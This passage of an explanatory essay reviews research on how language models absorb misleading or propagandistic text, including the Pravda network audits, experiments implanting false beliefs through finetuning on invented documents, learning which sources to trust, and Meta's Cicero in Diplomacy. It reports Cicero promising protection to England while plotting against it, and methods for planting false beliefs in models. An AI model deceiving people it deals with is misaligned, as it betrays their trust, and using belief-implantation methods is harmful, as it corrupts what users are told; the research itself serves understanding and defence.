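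They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counting some answers as failures even though they flagged the claim as false. Their own figure also depends on their choice of questions. Each question produced 32 answers, so the 416 answers are much weaker evidence than answers to 416 different questions would be. Ordinary users can't infer from either the 5% or the 33% figure how often to expect a false answer.

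A data void doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. If a propagandist invents a story about a secret laboratory in Armenia, no reliable newspaper will have covered it, so the story creates its own void. Publishing it on 100 sites then makes it easy to find. Lawfare describes propagandists exploiting voids in this way, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting them. The Harvard audit acknowledges that some voids may be artificial. Its results are better evidence of when the network succeeds than of what its owners intended.

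These citations also came through web search, so they are weak evidence about pretraining. Neither audit tested whether the articles had changed a model's weights, which researchers could do by turning off the model's web search and comparing its answers with those of a similar model trained without the articles.

NewsGuard's newest published test of the network's influence examined the free version of Claude in late April 2026. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to questions like those ordinary users ask, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, Claude cited such media in 4% of answers. If that rate hadn't changed, three or more such answers out of 20 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Something may therefore have changed, but this test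 also used different false claims, and some of its questions were about the same claim.

In one answer, Claude wrongly confirmed that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing the Tisza river to avoid military service. It cited a Pravda site and an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT. The RT article gave a total of 45 deaths, so Claude could have caught the error by reading its own source. Marchl and colleagues also quote Marc Faddoul, director of the research group AI Forensics. He suggested that articles exposing the network might help it, because search engines tend to rank a site higher when more pages link to it.

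Marchl and colleagues put the network's output for 2025 at 6.3 million articles repeating 115 false claims. Some developers now exclude its sites from training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* did for its Russian data. But removing the sites doesn't remove the claims. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) used trained assistants to read 2,183 search results in nine languages and mark those that supported Russian propaganda narratives. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the results they marked, because the same narratives also appeared on mainstream sites.

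## Does training average out misleading text or absorb it?

Developers can't remove every misleading page from a corpus, but they may not need to if training averages out the errors. Experiments suggest that it does to some extent when the errors contradict one another, but usually not when they all follow the same rule or fit the same false account. Most of this evidence comes from small models or from text that researchers wrote themselves.

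### Why errors might cancel

Suppose 100 people each write an article about a drug trial in which 60 patients improved. Seventy give the right number, and the other 30 make careless slips, writing 50, 66, 600 and so on. The accurate writers agree because they are all describing the same trial. The slips have no common cause, so no wrong number appears more than a few times. A model trained on these articles should therefore give 60 a far higher probability than any other number.

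The slips are random errors, meaning falsehoods that follow no pattern and so disagree with one another. If the 30 writers had all reported that 80 patients improved, their articles would form a coherent falsehood, a set of false statements that follow a single rule or story. A model trained on the articles could then plausibly learn 80 instead of 60, and it probably would if 70 writers rather than 30 had reported 80.

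Training can also teach a model to tell accurate documents from inaccurate ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed this with a one-layer toy model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. When true statements tended to appear near other true statements, the model developed an internal signal that separated true from false, because the signal helped it predict what came next. But a model that recognises an inaccurate document can lower its loss by continuing it inaccurately.

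Real pretraining doesn't steadily improve a model's grasp of truth. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then judges common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between tracking what was true and what merely sounded true. Averaging is likely to fail on misconceptions because many people repeat the same error.

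### Contradictory mathematics

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared with one correct and one wrong worked solution, so correct solutions had no advantage in frequency. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c instead of ab + ac.

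The usual way to test such a model is to check whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. This exaggerates the model's preference for truth. Suppose a problem has one correct solution and twelve possible wrong ones, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution easily beats any single rival, although the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong solutions:

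share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(each possible wrong solution)]

In this example the share is 50 / (50 + 50), or 50%. Any model that merely reproduces how often correct and wrong solutions appear in the corpus will score 50%, however many forms the errors take. A higher share means training favoured correct solutions.

With random errors, the share was 59.0% for a model with 86 million parameters, so training favoured the truth, but only by 9 points. The share would have been 77.6% if the correct solution had been compared with only the wrong one in the corpus. On a second corpus, the share was 59.4%. Smaller models scored below 50% on the first corpus, partly because they gave some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in it.

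Models of every size showed no preference for truth when the false rules were consistent. They favored the correct solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of cases. Shares below 50% don't show a preference for falsehood here, because the false rules produced slightly shorter solutions, which are easier to predict. Among solutions of equal length, the shares ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

False solutions that outnumbered correct ones also did more harm when their errors were consistent. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. In a corpus with four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions 36% of the probability, although they made up only 20% of the text.

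Training can also fail to filter out falsehoods that vary predictably. In another experiment, Krestnikov made each wrong answer by adding one of ten amounts to the correct one, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution a share of 43–45%, compared with 54–57% when the errors were random. Yet the correct solution still beat the wrong one that the rule produced. The lower share may therefore mean that the models were less confident in the arithmetic, not that they had adopted the false rule. Blodget's ratings were similarly predictable, since public news about deals could partly reveal which companies might pay his bank.

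The models did favor the correct solution over one consistent false rule, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and higher in smaller models. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception. It may matter for expert commentary, which often surrounds one false step with sound reasoning, but one result in arithmetic is weak evidence about that.

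The paper's first version explained its results by compression, the idea that one true rule takes less space to store than a list of unrelated errors. Krestnikov has since withdrawn two experiments as evidence for this. In one, the model ranked the correct solution above a wrong one 47% of the time with one false rule and 79% with two. But the correct solution's share of the probability stayed at 48%, so the model had only divided the same probability between two wrong solutions. In the other, false rules that required the model to store more numbers seemed to do worse, but this effect also disappeared once all the wrong solutions were included.

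These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Mathematics also differs from market commentary because correct solutions to different problems follow the same rules and so support one another, whereas the soundness of one company is little evidence of the soundness of another. On the other hand, a large model has learned many facts about the world that may contradict a false story. So far, only the result for consistent falsehoods has held in ordinary text. When Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", models trained on both versions favoured the original in only 46–49% of comparisons.

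### Why planned deception resembles a coherent falsehood

A careless analyst may overvalue or undervalue a company, but one who wants to sell her shares needs readers to overvalue it. The fund manager with the doubtful drug company therefore chooses one conclusion and leaves out anything that doesn't fit it, because a contradiction might make readers suspicious. Analysts who believe her then repeat the same story.

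The deceptions may partly cancel out across a whole market. Owners of a large bank's shares have reason to praise it, while short sellers have reason to attack it. A small company may have only one interested author, with no opposing slant to offset theirs. State media are a harder case, because a government can give thousands of articles the same slant for years.

Consistency also makes larger models more likely to absorb false claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) finetuned a 70-billion-parameter model on invented documents that treated a false claim as true. Making the documents more consistent with one detailed story increased the model's belief substantially. Making them more realistic had much less effect, and replacing fictional people and institutions with well-known ones made no clear difference. The model typically began to accept a claim only after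 training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, far more than one manager is likely to write.

No known experiment has trained a model on commentary that experts wrote to deceive their rivals. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, came closer by using real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The posts were not expert commentary, and the study didn't establish why people wrote them.

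The researchers trained copies of one model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the misleading posts, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number from the posts, 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. Searching the answers for 183 would therefore have missed more than half of the false claims.

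A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When the training text gave the true count of 24 but described "arrests for arson", 58% of answers repeated the arson story. When it gave the false count of 183 but described the charges accurately, none did. Correcting a figure in an expert's article may therefore not stop a model from learning the article's misleading story.

### Ten articles or one

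Copying can turn a single random error into a coherent falsehood. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each source is right 70% of the time. Ten sources investigate independently, and all report that it is sound. By Bayes' rule,

P(sound | ten independent reports) = 0.7¹⁰ / (0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰) ≈ 99.98%

If one source investigated and nine websites copied its article, the copies add nothing:

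P(sound | one report and nine copies) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 70%

The reader sees ten agreeing articles in both cases. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule based only on the reports' content can give the right answer in both. A reader has to know something about where the reports came from.

Perfect agreement is a reason to suspect copying, because ten independent sources of this quality would all agree less than 3% of the time. A reader who initially thinks copying and independence are equally likely should therefore end up only 71% confident that the company is sound.

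Pretraining makes no such adjustment by itself, because every copy counts in the loss as more text to predict. Removing duplicates helps, but standard methods look for shared wording. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested one such method on 200 news articles. The method matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that language models had reworded. An author who adapts other people's arguments, as Left did with analysts' notes, could avoid detection in the same way.

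Copying is common even in ordinary news. Metales and colleagues found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English articles, and the true share is probably higher because their sample left out many of the matching articles. Most of the copying was innocent, such as newspapers printing the same agency story, but it still allows one misled reporter's claim to appear in many outlets as if each had confirmed it separately.

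Repeated copies of a claim can also sway a model that reads them without being trained on them. When Metales and colleagues showed Llama 3.2, a small open model, one report of each false claim about an invented person, it accepted 6% of the claims. When they showed it three identical reports from different outlets, it accepted 71%. For phi4, a larger model, the rate rose from 21% to 90%. These figures apply to retrieval and don't measure how much training on copies changes a model's weights.

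### Training on documents marked as false

Other people sometimes expose a misleading article, and their warnings enter the corpus too. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues tested whether models learn from such warnings in *Negation Neglect* (2026). They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook. For each claim, they generated many documents that treated it as true. Before and after the text of each document, they added several sentences saying that the story was false and that nobody should believe it.

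They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim. They asked each copy 50 questions, some direct and some designed to check whether it was just repeating a phrase. The table gives the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Finetuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
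| Finetuning on documents marked as false | 88.6% |
| The marked documents in its input, without finetuning | 15.3% |
| Finetuning on documents that also gave the true account | 39.9% |
| Finetuning on denials within the sentence (two claims) | 0% and 7% |

The warnings had almost no effect when the model was trained on the documents. It mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its input, so it could interpret the warnings. Putting warnings before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help either. The same effect appeared in other models, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, and when the documents called the story fictional or gave it a 3% chance of being true.

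Adding the true account, such as the name of the sprinter who won, more than halved belief in the false claim. Denials worked best in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The 7% came from documents saying that an invented man was not a dentist. The model denied that he was one when asked openly, but still sometimes filled in a blank with "dentist", apparently because it had learned to associate the word with him.

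The position of a denial may matter because of how the loss function works. When a warning stands in a separate sentence, training still has to make every word of the false sentence more likely, whereas a denial within the sentence changes which words are trained. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a model can fit the marked documents equally well without believing them. Mayne and colleagues showed this by adding training examples in which the model answered questions without endorsing the claim. The model learned to predict the documents and still denied the claim. When they removed those examples and continued training on the documents, the belief quickly returned. They conclude that models tend to represent such claims as true, but they don't know why.

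This suggests exposés could spread the claims they expose. Suppose a journalist reprints the fund manager's article in full, between a headline calling it fraudulent and a paragraph repeating the accusation. Her page resembles the documents that produced 88.6% belief. If she also explains that the drug failed its trial, her page resembles the documents that produced 39.9%. She could do better by writing "the drug did not work" wherever she mentions the claim, and quoting only what readers need as evidence. The bushfire experiment suggests she should replace the manager's misleading phrases as well as any false figures.

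Retracted scientific papers may be a real example, because journals often leave the text online under a short notice. The *Negation Neglect* team has informally described rough early tests in which models sometimes repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked a relevant question, yet mentioned the retraction when asked about the paper itself. Such cases are hard to interpret because the corpus may also contain copies from before the retraction.

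The results also complicate a proposal to protect models by training them on labelled falsehoods. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) recommends that 5–10% of the finetuning text consist of false claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction. This might work if the examples teach the model to reject a claim when someone asks about it, as the extra examples did for Mayne and colleagues. But a developer who only labels false documents as false could teach the model the falsehoods.

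### Does this happen in pretraining?

Models don't always ignore such labels. If they did, they should believe that Harry Potter is real. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked an ordinary model whether various people, places and things were real or fictional, and it could tell the two apart. Something in normal training therefore teaches models to separate fiction from fact.

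Models may learn that Harry Potter is fictional from the many web pages that discuss him as a character, name his author and review the films, rather than from labels. Those pages coherently describe him as fiction, much as a denial within a sentence describes a claim as false. A misleading article about a small company may have a correction notice but no comparable body of text explaining what was wrong with it.

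Finetuning may also do damage that pretraining doesn't. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) finetuned finished models on invented documents and then asked about unrelated names. The probability one model gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, although the documents weren't about him. When the researchers added such documents between pretraining and finetuning, the model's belief in unrelated made-up things rose by only about 5 points.

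Yet that model still gave the invented people and organisations in the documents a 94–95% chance of being real, compared with 53% for a similar model that hadn't seen the documents. Earlier training therefore prevented most of the side effects but not the false belief. Nutter and colleagues didn't test warnings, so a model may still learn to heed them during pretraining, when it sees many kinds of labelled text. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of this and got mixed results. They trained only a small set of added weights rather than the whole model, and nobody has repeated their main experiment in full pretraining.

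The better reason to hope that training averages out misleading text is that true accounts usually outnumber misleading ones. Models in the main *Negation Neglect* experiment were trained on thousands of documents built around a false claim and few or none that described what really happened. Mayne and colleagues have said informally that when half the documents asserted a claim and half negated it within the sentence itself, the models' belief in the more absurd claims fell to nearly zero.

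Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of four models on statements about well-established facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share that were false. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. The models' existing knowledge probably helped them resist the false statements when true and false were equally common. Krestnikov's models, which had no such knowledge, assigned about half the probability to consistent false rules.

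Later training on true statements may not repair all the damage from false ones. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on false capitals in place of the true ones, then on the true capitals. It again preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But when they used its yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cities, the choice was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The same procedure was right 88.4% of the time for models that had never trained on the false capitals. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones from the start, as they usually do on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

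Both a model's earlier knowledge and many accurate pages therefore contradict a famous falsehood such as a wrong capital, but perhaps neither contradicts the fund manager's article. If the archive holds only a handful of articles on her drug company, and the people who know about the failing drug have kept quiet, training has little to average her article against. A model could still discount the article if it had learned to distrust authors like her.

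## Can a model learn during training which authors to distrust?

A model could learn to distrust the fund manager if its training data showed that her claims are often false. Her articles would need something that identifies her, such as a byline, a web address or a distinctive style. The data would also need to include later evidence about her claims, such as trial results or court filings. The model would have to link her articles to that evidence, although they are usually in different documents. That link would then have to reduce how much the model absorbs from her next article, before anyone knows whether it is true.

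Knowing how honest an analyst is wouldn't help a model much in predicting her own articles, but it can help in predicting what other people write. Suppose she writes that a drug works, a second analyst writes that it doesn't, and the corpus also contains a hospital's report on the drug. A model will predict the report better if it gives more weight to the analyst whose past claims agreed with such reports. Researchers have produced this kind of learning with invented sources, but no known study has found it for real experts who mislead their rivals.

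### Two invented news sources

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested a very simple version of this question in *Taken out of context*. They invented 60 chatbots and finetuned GPT-3 on two conflicting descriptions of each, one beginning with the name TechNews and the other with BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with one of the two. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

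| Unsourced descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Model's answers that agreed with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model followed it 92% of the time, averaged over five training runs. This is sensible, because following TechNews that often would give the right answer for 71% of new chatbots, compared with 62.5% if the model followed it only 75% of the time. But the model would also repeat most of TechNews's errors.

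The task was much easier than judging experts. Every description named its source, the two sources always disagreed, and neither had a motive to lie. The model only had to repeat a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make it behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, the results were inconclusive.

### Absorbing less from an unreliable source

GPT-3 was trained on all these documents in one round, so the experiment can't show whether a source's record changes how a model learns from its later claims. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) split the training into two stages, with the source's record in the first and its later claims in the second.

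The researchers finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about famous people, with each name replaced by a random string such as "xyz". Other documents defined the strings, saying for example that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random tags, which stood for two sources. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. If a reliable definition said that "xyz" meant Cleopatra, the answers described "xyz" as a queen. An unreliable definition might say that "abc" meant Socrates when the answers placed "abc" in Britain.

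In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new strings, with no questions or answers to confirm them. The model later answered questions about these strings more accurately if their definitions had the reliable tag. The tags meant nothing before the experiment, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The paper calls this implicit meta-learning because the model learned how much to learn from each source without anyone training it to.

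The effect was small but held across 20 training runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in other language models and in an image-recognition network.

The researchers don't fully know why this happens. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag tended to adjust the weights in the same direction as learning the matching answers. This was less true of definitions with the unreliable tag. The researchers couldn't detect from the model's internal activity which tag had introduced a string, so the model probably doesn't check the source when it answers.

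The effect was also fragile. It disappeared in most tests when the definition gave the person's name before the string. When the researchers asked directly whom a string stood for, definitions with a new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this result, but the reliable tag did better than the new one when they combined both stages.

In these experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with other documents, whether or not those documents were true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could learn to treat conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as reliable for this reason. If nine websites copy the fund manager's article, the copies could make her look reliable too.

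### Tests on larger models and other data

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains both results as a kind of inference, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because that would explain why other documents agree with it. No known study has repeated either experiment with real commentary or in full pretraining.

Slocum and colleagues tested a related idea on their 70-billion-parameter model. Besides replacing fictional experts and institutions with famous ones, they removed every affiliation and sign of credibility from their false documents. The model believed the claims just as much. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, but it also made many documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

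This result is compatible with the experiments with invented sources, because each model trained on 40,000 documents supporting the same false claim, alongside ordinary web pages, and no source that was more reliable disputed it. But the result suggests that what a model learned about sources in pretraining gives little protection against a false claim that nobody contradicts, as may happen with the fund manager's article.

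Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tried having a separate judge decide which claims a model should distrust. They trained small models on a stream of true and false claims. Models that learned from the most surprising claims absorbed nearly every lie about things they already knew, and models that learned from randomly chosen claims absorbed a similar share. Requiring a judge to approve each claim removed lies only as far as the judge was accurate, so the judge still has to know whom to trust. When the judge was another language model, it rejected true claims that had no source, and even some well-sourced corrections of its own beliefs.

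### Truthful and untruthful personas

Most web pages don't reliably identify their author, but truthful authors may write in similar ways. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that models group authors by shared features of their writing and learn a truthful "persona" and an untruthful one. A model could then judge an unfamiliar author by which group's writing theirs resembles.

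Researchers tested this by finetuning Alpaca, an early chatbot, on questions about common misconceptions. Training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers to other questions from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The model seems to have changed which kind of author it imitated. It probably wasn't learning the answers, since the test questions concerned different facts. Training on ordinary question-and-answer sets didn't have the same effect.

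Part of the improvement may have been superficial, because many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

A second experiment shows when grouping authors can work. Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on sums written by invented authors. Each mathematical symbol had a true meaning and a false one, so a symbol might truly mean addition while some authors used it for subtraction.

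In one corpus, two authors were usually right about all four symbols and one was usually wrong about all of them. When a new author then used three symbols correctly, the model predicted that she would be right about the fourth. In another corpus, each author was right about only two symbols. Here the model predicted that the most truthful new author would be wrong about the fourth symbol, because the familiar author she most resembled was wrong about it.

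Personas may therefore help a model distrust a website that is wrong about almost everything. The fund manager is harder to assign to a persona because she is right about most companies and writes like an honest analyst. Joshi and colleagues also labelled each author in their arithmetic experiment, whereas a model reading the web has to infer who is writing. They acknowledge that the features models use to recognise truthful authors could be spurious.

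### Labelling pages during pretraining

Developers could make sources easier to recognise by adding labels. In standard pretraining, a model is trained on the text of a web page but not its address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) studies putting the address in front of the text.

This can make training much more efficient. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with web addresses did as well, on average over nine tasks, as an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic and quality didn't help. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that more detailed quality scores did help, but that combining them with addresses brought no further gain.

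Faster learning isn't evidence that the model distrusts some sources. *Metadata Conditioning* offers two possible explanations for the gain. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or the labels may only help it organise the corpus, without teaching it which sources are good. To tell these apart, researchers could plant false claims about new subjects on reliable and unreliable sites and see which claims the model absorbs.

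Labels also can't make up for a missing track record. In the DCLM web corpus, the top 2% of addresses have more than about 100 documents each and cover 65.1% of the data, while the rest comes from addresses with shorter records. A large financial website has a long record, but if all its contributors share one label, dishonest contributors seem more reliable than they are because the label also covers honest ones.

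### Cicero and the Diplomacy players

The clearest example of training on messages between rivals comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete to control Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their moves at the same time. Players usually need one another's help to advance, but they don't have to keep their promises.

Meta built a program called Cicero to play Diplomacy with people. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe finetuning its language model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. A model that only imitated these messages would have learned to lie as the players did. The developers wanted Cicero's messages to match its plans, so they needed to know what each message would mean if its author were sincere.

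The developers first looked for turns in which players had broken their word, according to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022). They used a language model to estimate, from each turn's messages and moves, how likely someone was to begin the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". Accusations should be more likely after a player promises one move and makes another. The developers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. They chose that cutoff, so it doesn't measure how often players lied.

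Cicero's developers used the remaining turns to train a second model to predict players' moves from their conversations. This model then labelled every message in the full collection with the moves it implied. Suppose England promised to support France and then attacked. Labelling the promise with the attack would have taught Cicero to promise support when it planned to attack. The model labelled it with support instead, so Cicero learned to make that promise when it planned to keep it. The developers checked a small set of messages by hand, and the labels matched 97% of them, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

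Cicero's language model therefore trained on the lies too, but they were labeled as if they were sincere. Removing the suspicious turns improved only the model that produced the labels.

A planning program chose Cicero's moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit them. Experts reviewed messages written for 126 situations and judged 93% of them consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a model that saw only the conversation. Filters then removed some bad messages. In a test, one filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. Another blocked messages that would weaken Cicero's position, for example by telling an opponent where Cicero was about to attack. The developers therefore built Cicero to withhold information even while they tried to stop it from lying.

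### How Cicero treated other players' promises

Cicero didn't learn a list of dishonest players. Usernames were hidden during games, so nobody carried a reputation from one game to the next. It also didn't try to classify each message as true or false, although other researchers have trained classifiers to do that. Instead, it predicted what a player would do by combining the conversation with the player's interests:

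P(move) ∝ τ(move) · exp(Q(move) / λ)

Here τ is the probability that a human player would make the move after such a conversation, and Q is what the move is worth to that player. The number λ balances the two, and a smaller λ gives more weight to the player's interests.

Suppose England promises to withdraw its fleet, and people who make such promises keep them 80% of the time. If withdrawing and attacking are worth the same to England, Cicero predicts an 80% chance of withdrawal. If attacking is worth 0.2 more and λ is 0.1, the predicted chance of withdrawal falls to 35%. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England offered a truce if Cicero moved its armies out of two territories. Cicero moved its fleet away but kept the armies where they were, because moving them would have made it too vulnerable.

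Cicero showed a form of vigilance by giving a message more or less weight depending on the sender's incentives. This depended on a program that could estimate the value of every move, not on distrust that the language model had learned from its training text.

### Results and the dispute over honesty

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues write that they achieved this by making it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledge that some messages contradicted its plans.

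Peter Park and colleagues disputed the claim that Cicero was honest in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one game they describe, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. It then promised to protect England and told Germany that England believed the promise.

Cicero's design may explain how this could happen. Its planning program chose moves only for the current turn, while a model that imitated human players supplied the plans for later turns. A promise of future protection could therefore imitate what people say without being based on a plan. Cicero also revised its plans whenever it sent or received a message, so it could break a promise that had matched its plan at the time.

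*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later confirmed that Cicero could win most games but concluded that it hadn't mastered communication and persuasion. The paper lists keeping words and actions consistent among the skills that mastery requires. Cicero's victories are therefore weak evidence that it was honest, or that it was good at recognising lies.

### Why this is harder outside the game

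In the game Diplomacy, everyone sees each player's moves soon after the promises are made. Market prices are public, but a fund manager's trades usually stay private, and a share can fall after honest praise. Many silent security repairs are never explained publicly. In foreign policy, outsiders may see what an army did and still disagree about what its government intended, as they do about Ukraine's Kherson announcements.

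Even the accusations that helped Cicero's developers would be a poor guide elsewhere. A Diplomacy player usually finds out within minutes that an ally has attacked, but investors who bought from the fund manager may never learn that she was the seller. A model that relied on public accusations would trust liars nobody had caught, and might distrust honest short sellers whom angry companies had accused. Authors can also escape a bad record by changing their names, as Mitts found among pseudonymous short sellers.

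### Accurate on small matters, false on large ones

A complete record could still mislead a model that gave each author a single reliability score. Suppose the fund manager writes 100 articles. In 95 of them she has little at stake and tells the truth, and each article earns a reader who follows it $1,000. In the other five she is selling a large holding and lies, and each loses the reader $100,000. Her score is 95%, but a reader who followed all 100 articles would lose $405,000 overall.

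Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar problem in their experiment with tags. In one version, 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were true, compared with 5% of those with the unreliable tag. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions. The reliable tag's reputation outweighed direct evidence, which would benefit authors who lie only occasionally, as in Sobel's theory of credibility.

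A better score would depend on the claim as well as the author. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that Ashkinaze and colleagues, who built a test of how models use news sources, identified ignoring the claim as a central weakness of giving each source one overall rating. The fund manager's articles are always true when she has little at stake and always false when she is selling a large holding, but a model can rarely tell from the corpus which was the case.

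Pretraining also gives no extra weight to the lies that cost her readers the most money. The training loss is computed per token, so if her articles are equally long, the five false ones make up 5% of her text however much money readers lose. If she has been building her reputation for a single large lie, the corpus contains no earlier lie of hers to learn from. A model might still learn from other authors that people overpraise what they are about to sell, and apply that to her if her article discloses her holding.

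## Do models discount an interested source when they read it?

A model that finds the fund manager's article through a web search usually sees her byline and any disclosure of her holding, and it can heed warnings that it would mostly ignore in training. To judge her article well, it also needs vigilance, which means adjusting how much it believes a message according to the sender's competence, intentions and incentives. A vigilant reader still believes the manager when she has no reason to lie, but discounts her praise for shares she is selling.

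### How far a rational reader would discount

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how much a listener should believe someone who may be looking after herself. Their speaker weighs what the listener gains against what she gains:

joint reward = λ · (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) · (speaker's reward)

The weight λ is her benevolence. At λ = 1 she cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 only about herself. She considers what a trusting listener would do after each possible message, and favours messages that lead to a high joint reward:

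P(message) ∝ exp(β · expected joint reward)

A higher β means the speaker more reliably picks the message that best serves her purposes. The vigilant listener then uses Bayes' rule to compare how likely she would have been to send this message if the advice were good for him with how likely she would have been to send it if the advice were bad. If he doesn't know her reward or her benevolence, he averages over his beliefs about them.

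Suppose exactly one of two shares, A and B, will do well, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be the one. He gains 1 by buying the good share and nothing by buying the other. The fund manager recommends A. Her λ is 0.3, and β is 10. If she has no stake in either share, recommending the good one has a joint reward of 0.3 and recommending the other has none. She recommends the good one 95% of the time, so the reader should be 95% confident that A is the good share.

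Now suppose she is selling A and gains 1 if the reader buys it. If A is the good share, recommending it is worth 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 to her. If B is the good share, recommending A is still worth 0.7, while recommending B is worth only 0.3. Her own gain therefore leads her to recommend A at least 98% of the time whichever share is good, so the reader should be only 50.5% confident that A is the good one.

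The reader's confidence should depend on who gives the advice and what they recommend. If a close friend with a λ of 0.8 had the same stake and recommended A, the reader should be 99.8% confident in A. If the manager recommended B while selling A, the reader should be 99.7% confident in B, because she would rarely give up her own gain to recommend a bad share.

The speaker in the model expects a trusting listener, so the model doesn't cover deception between rivals in which one tells the truth because he expects the other to disbelieve it, as Kongming did.

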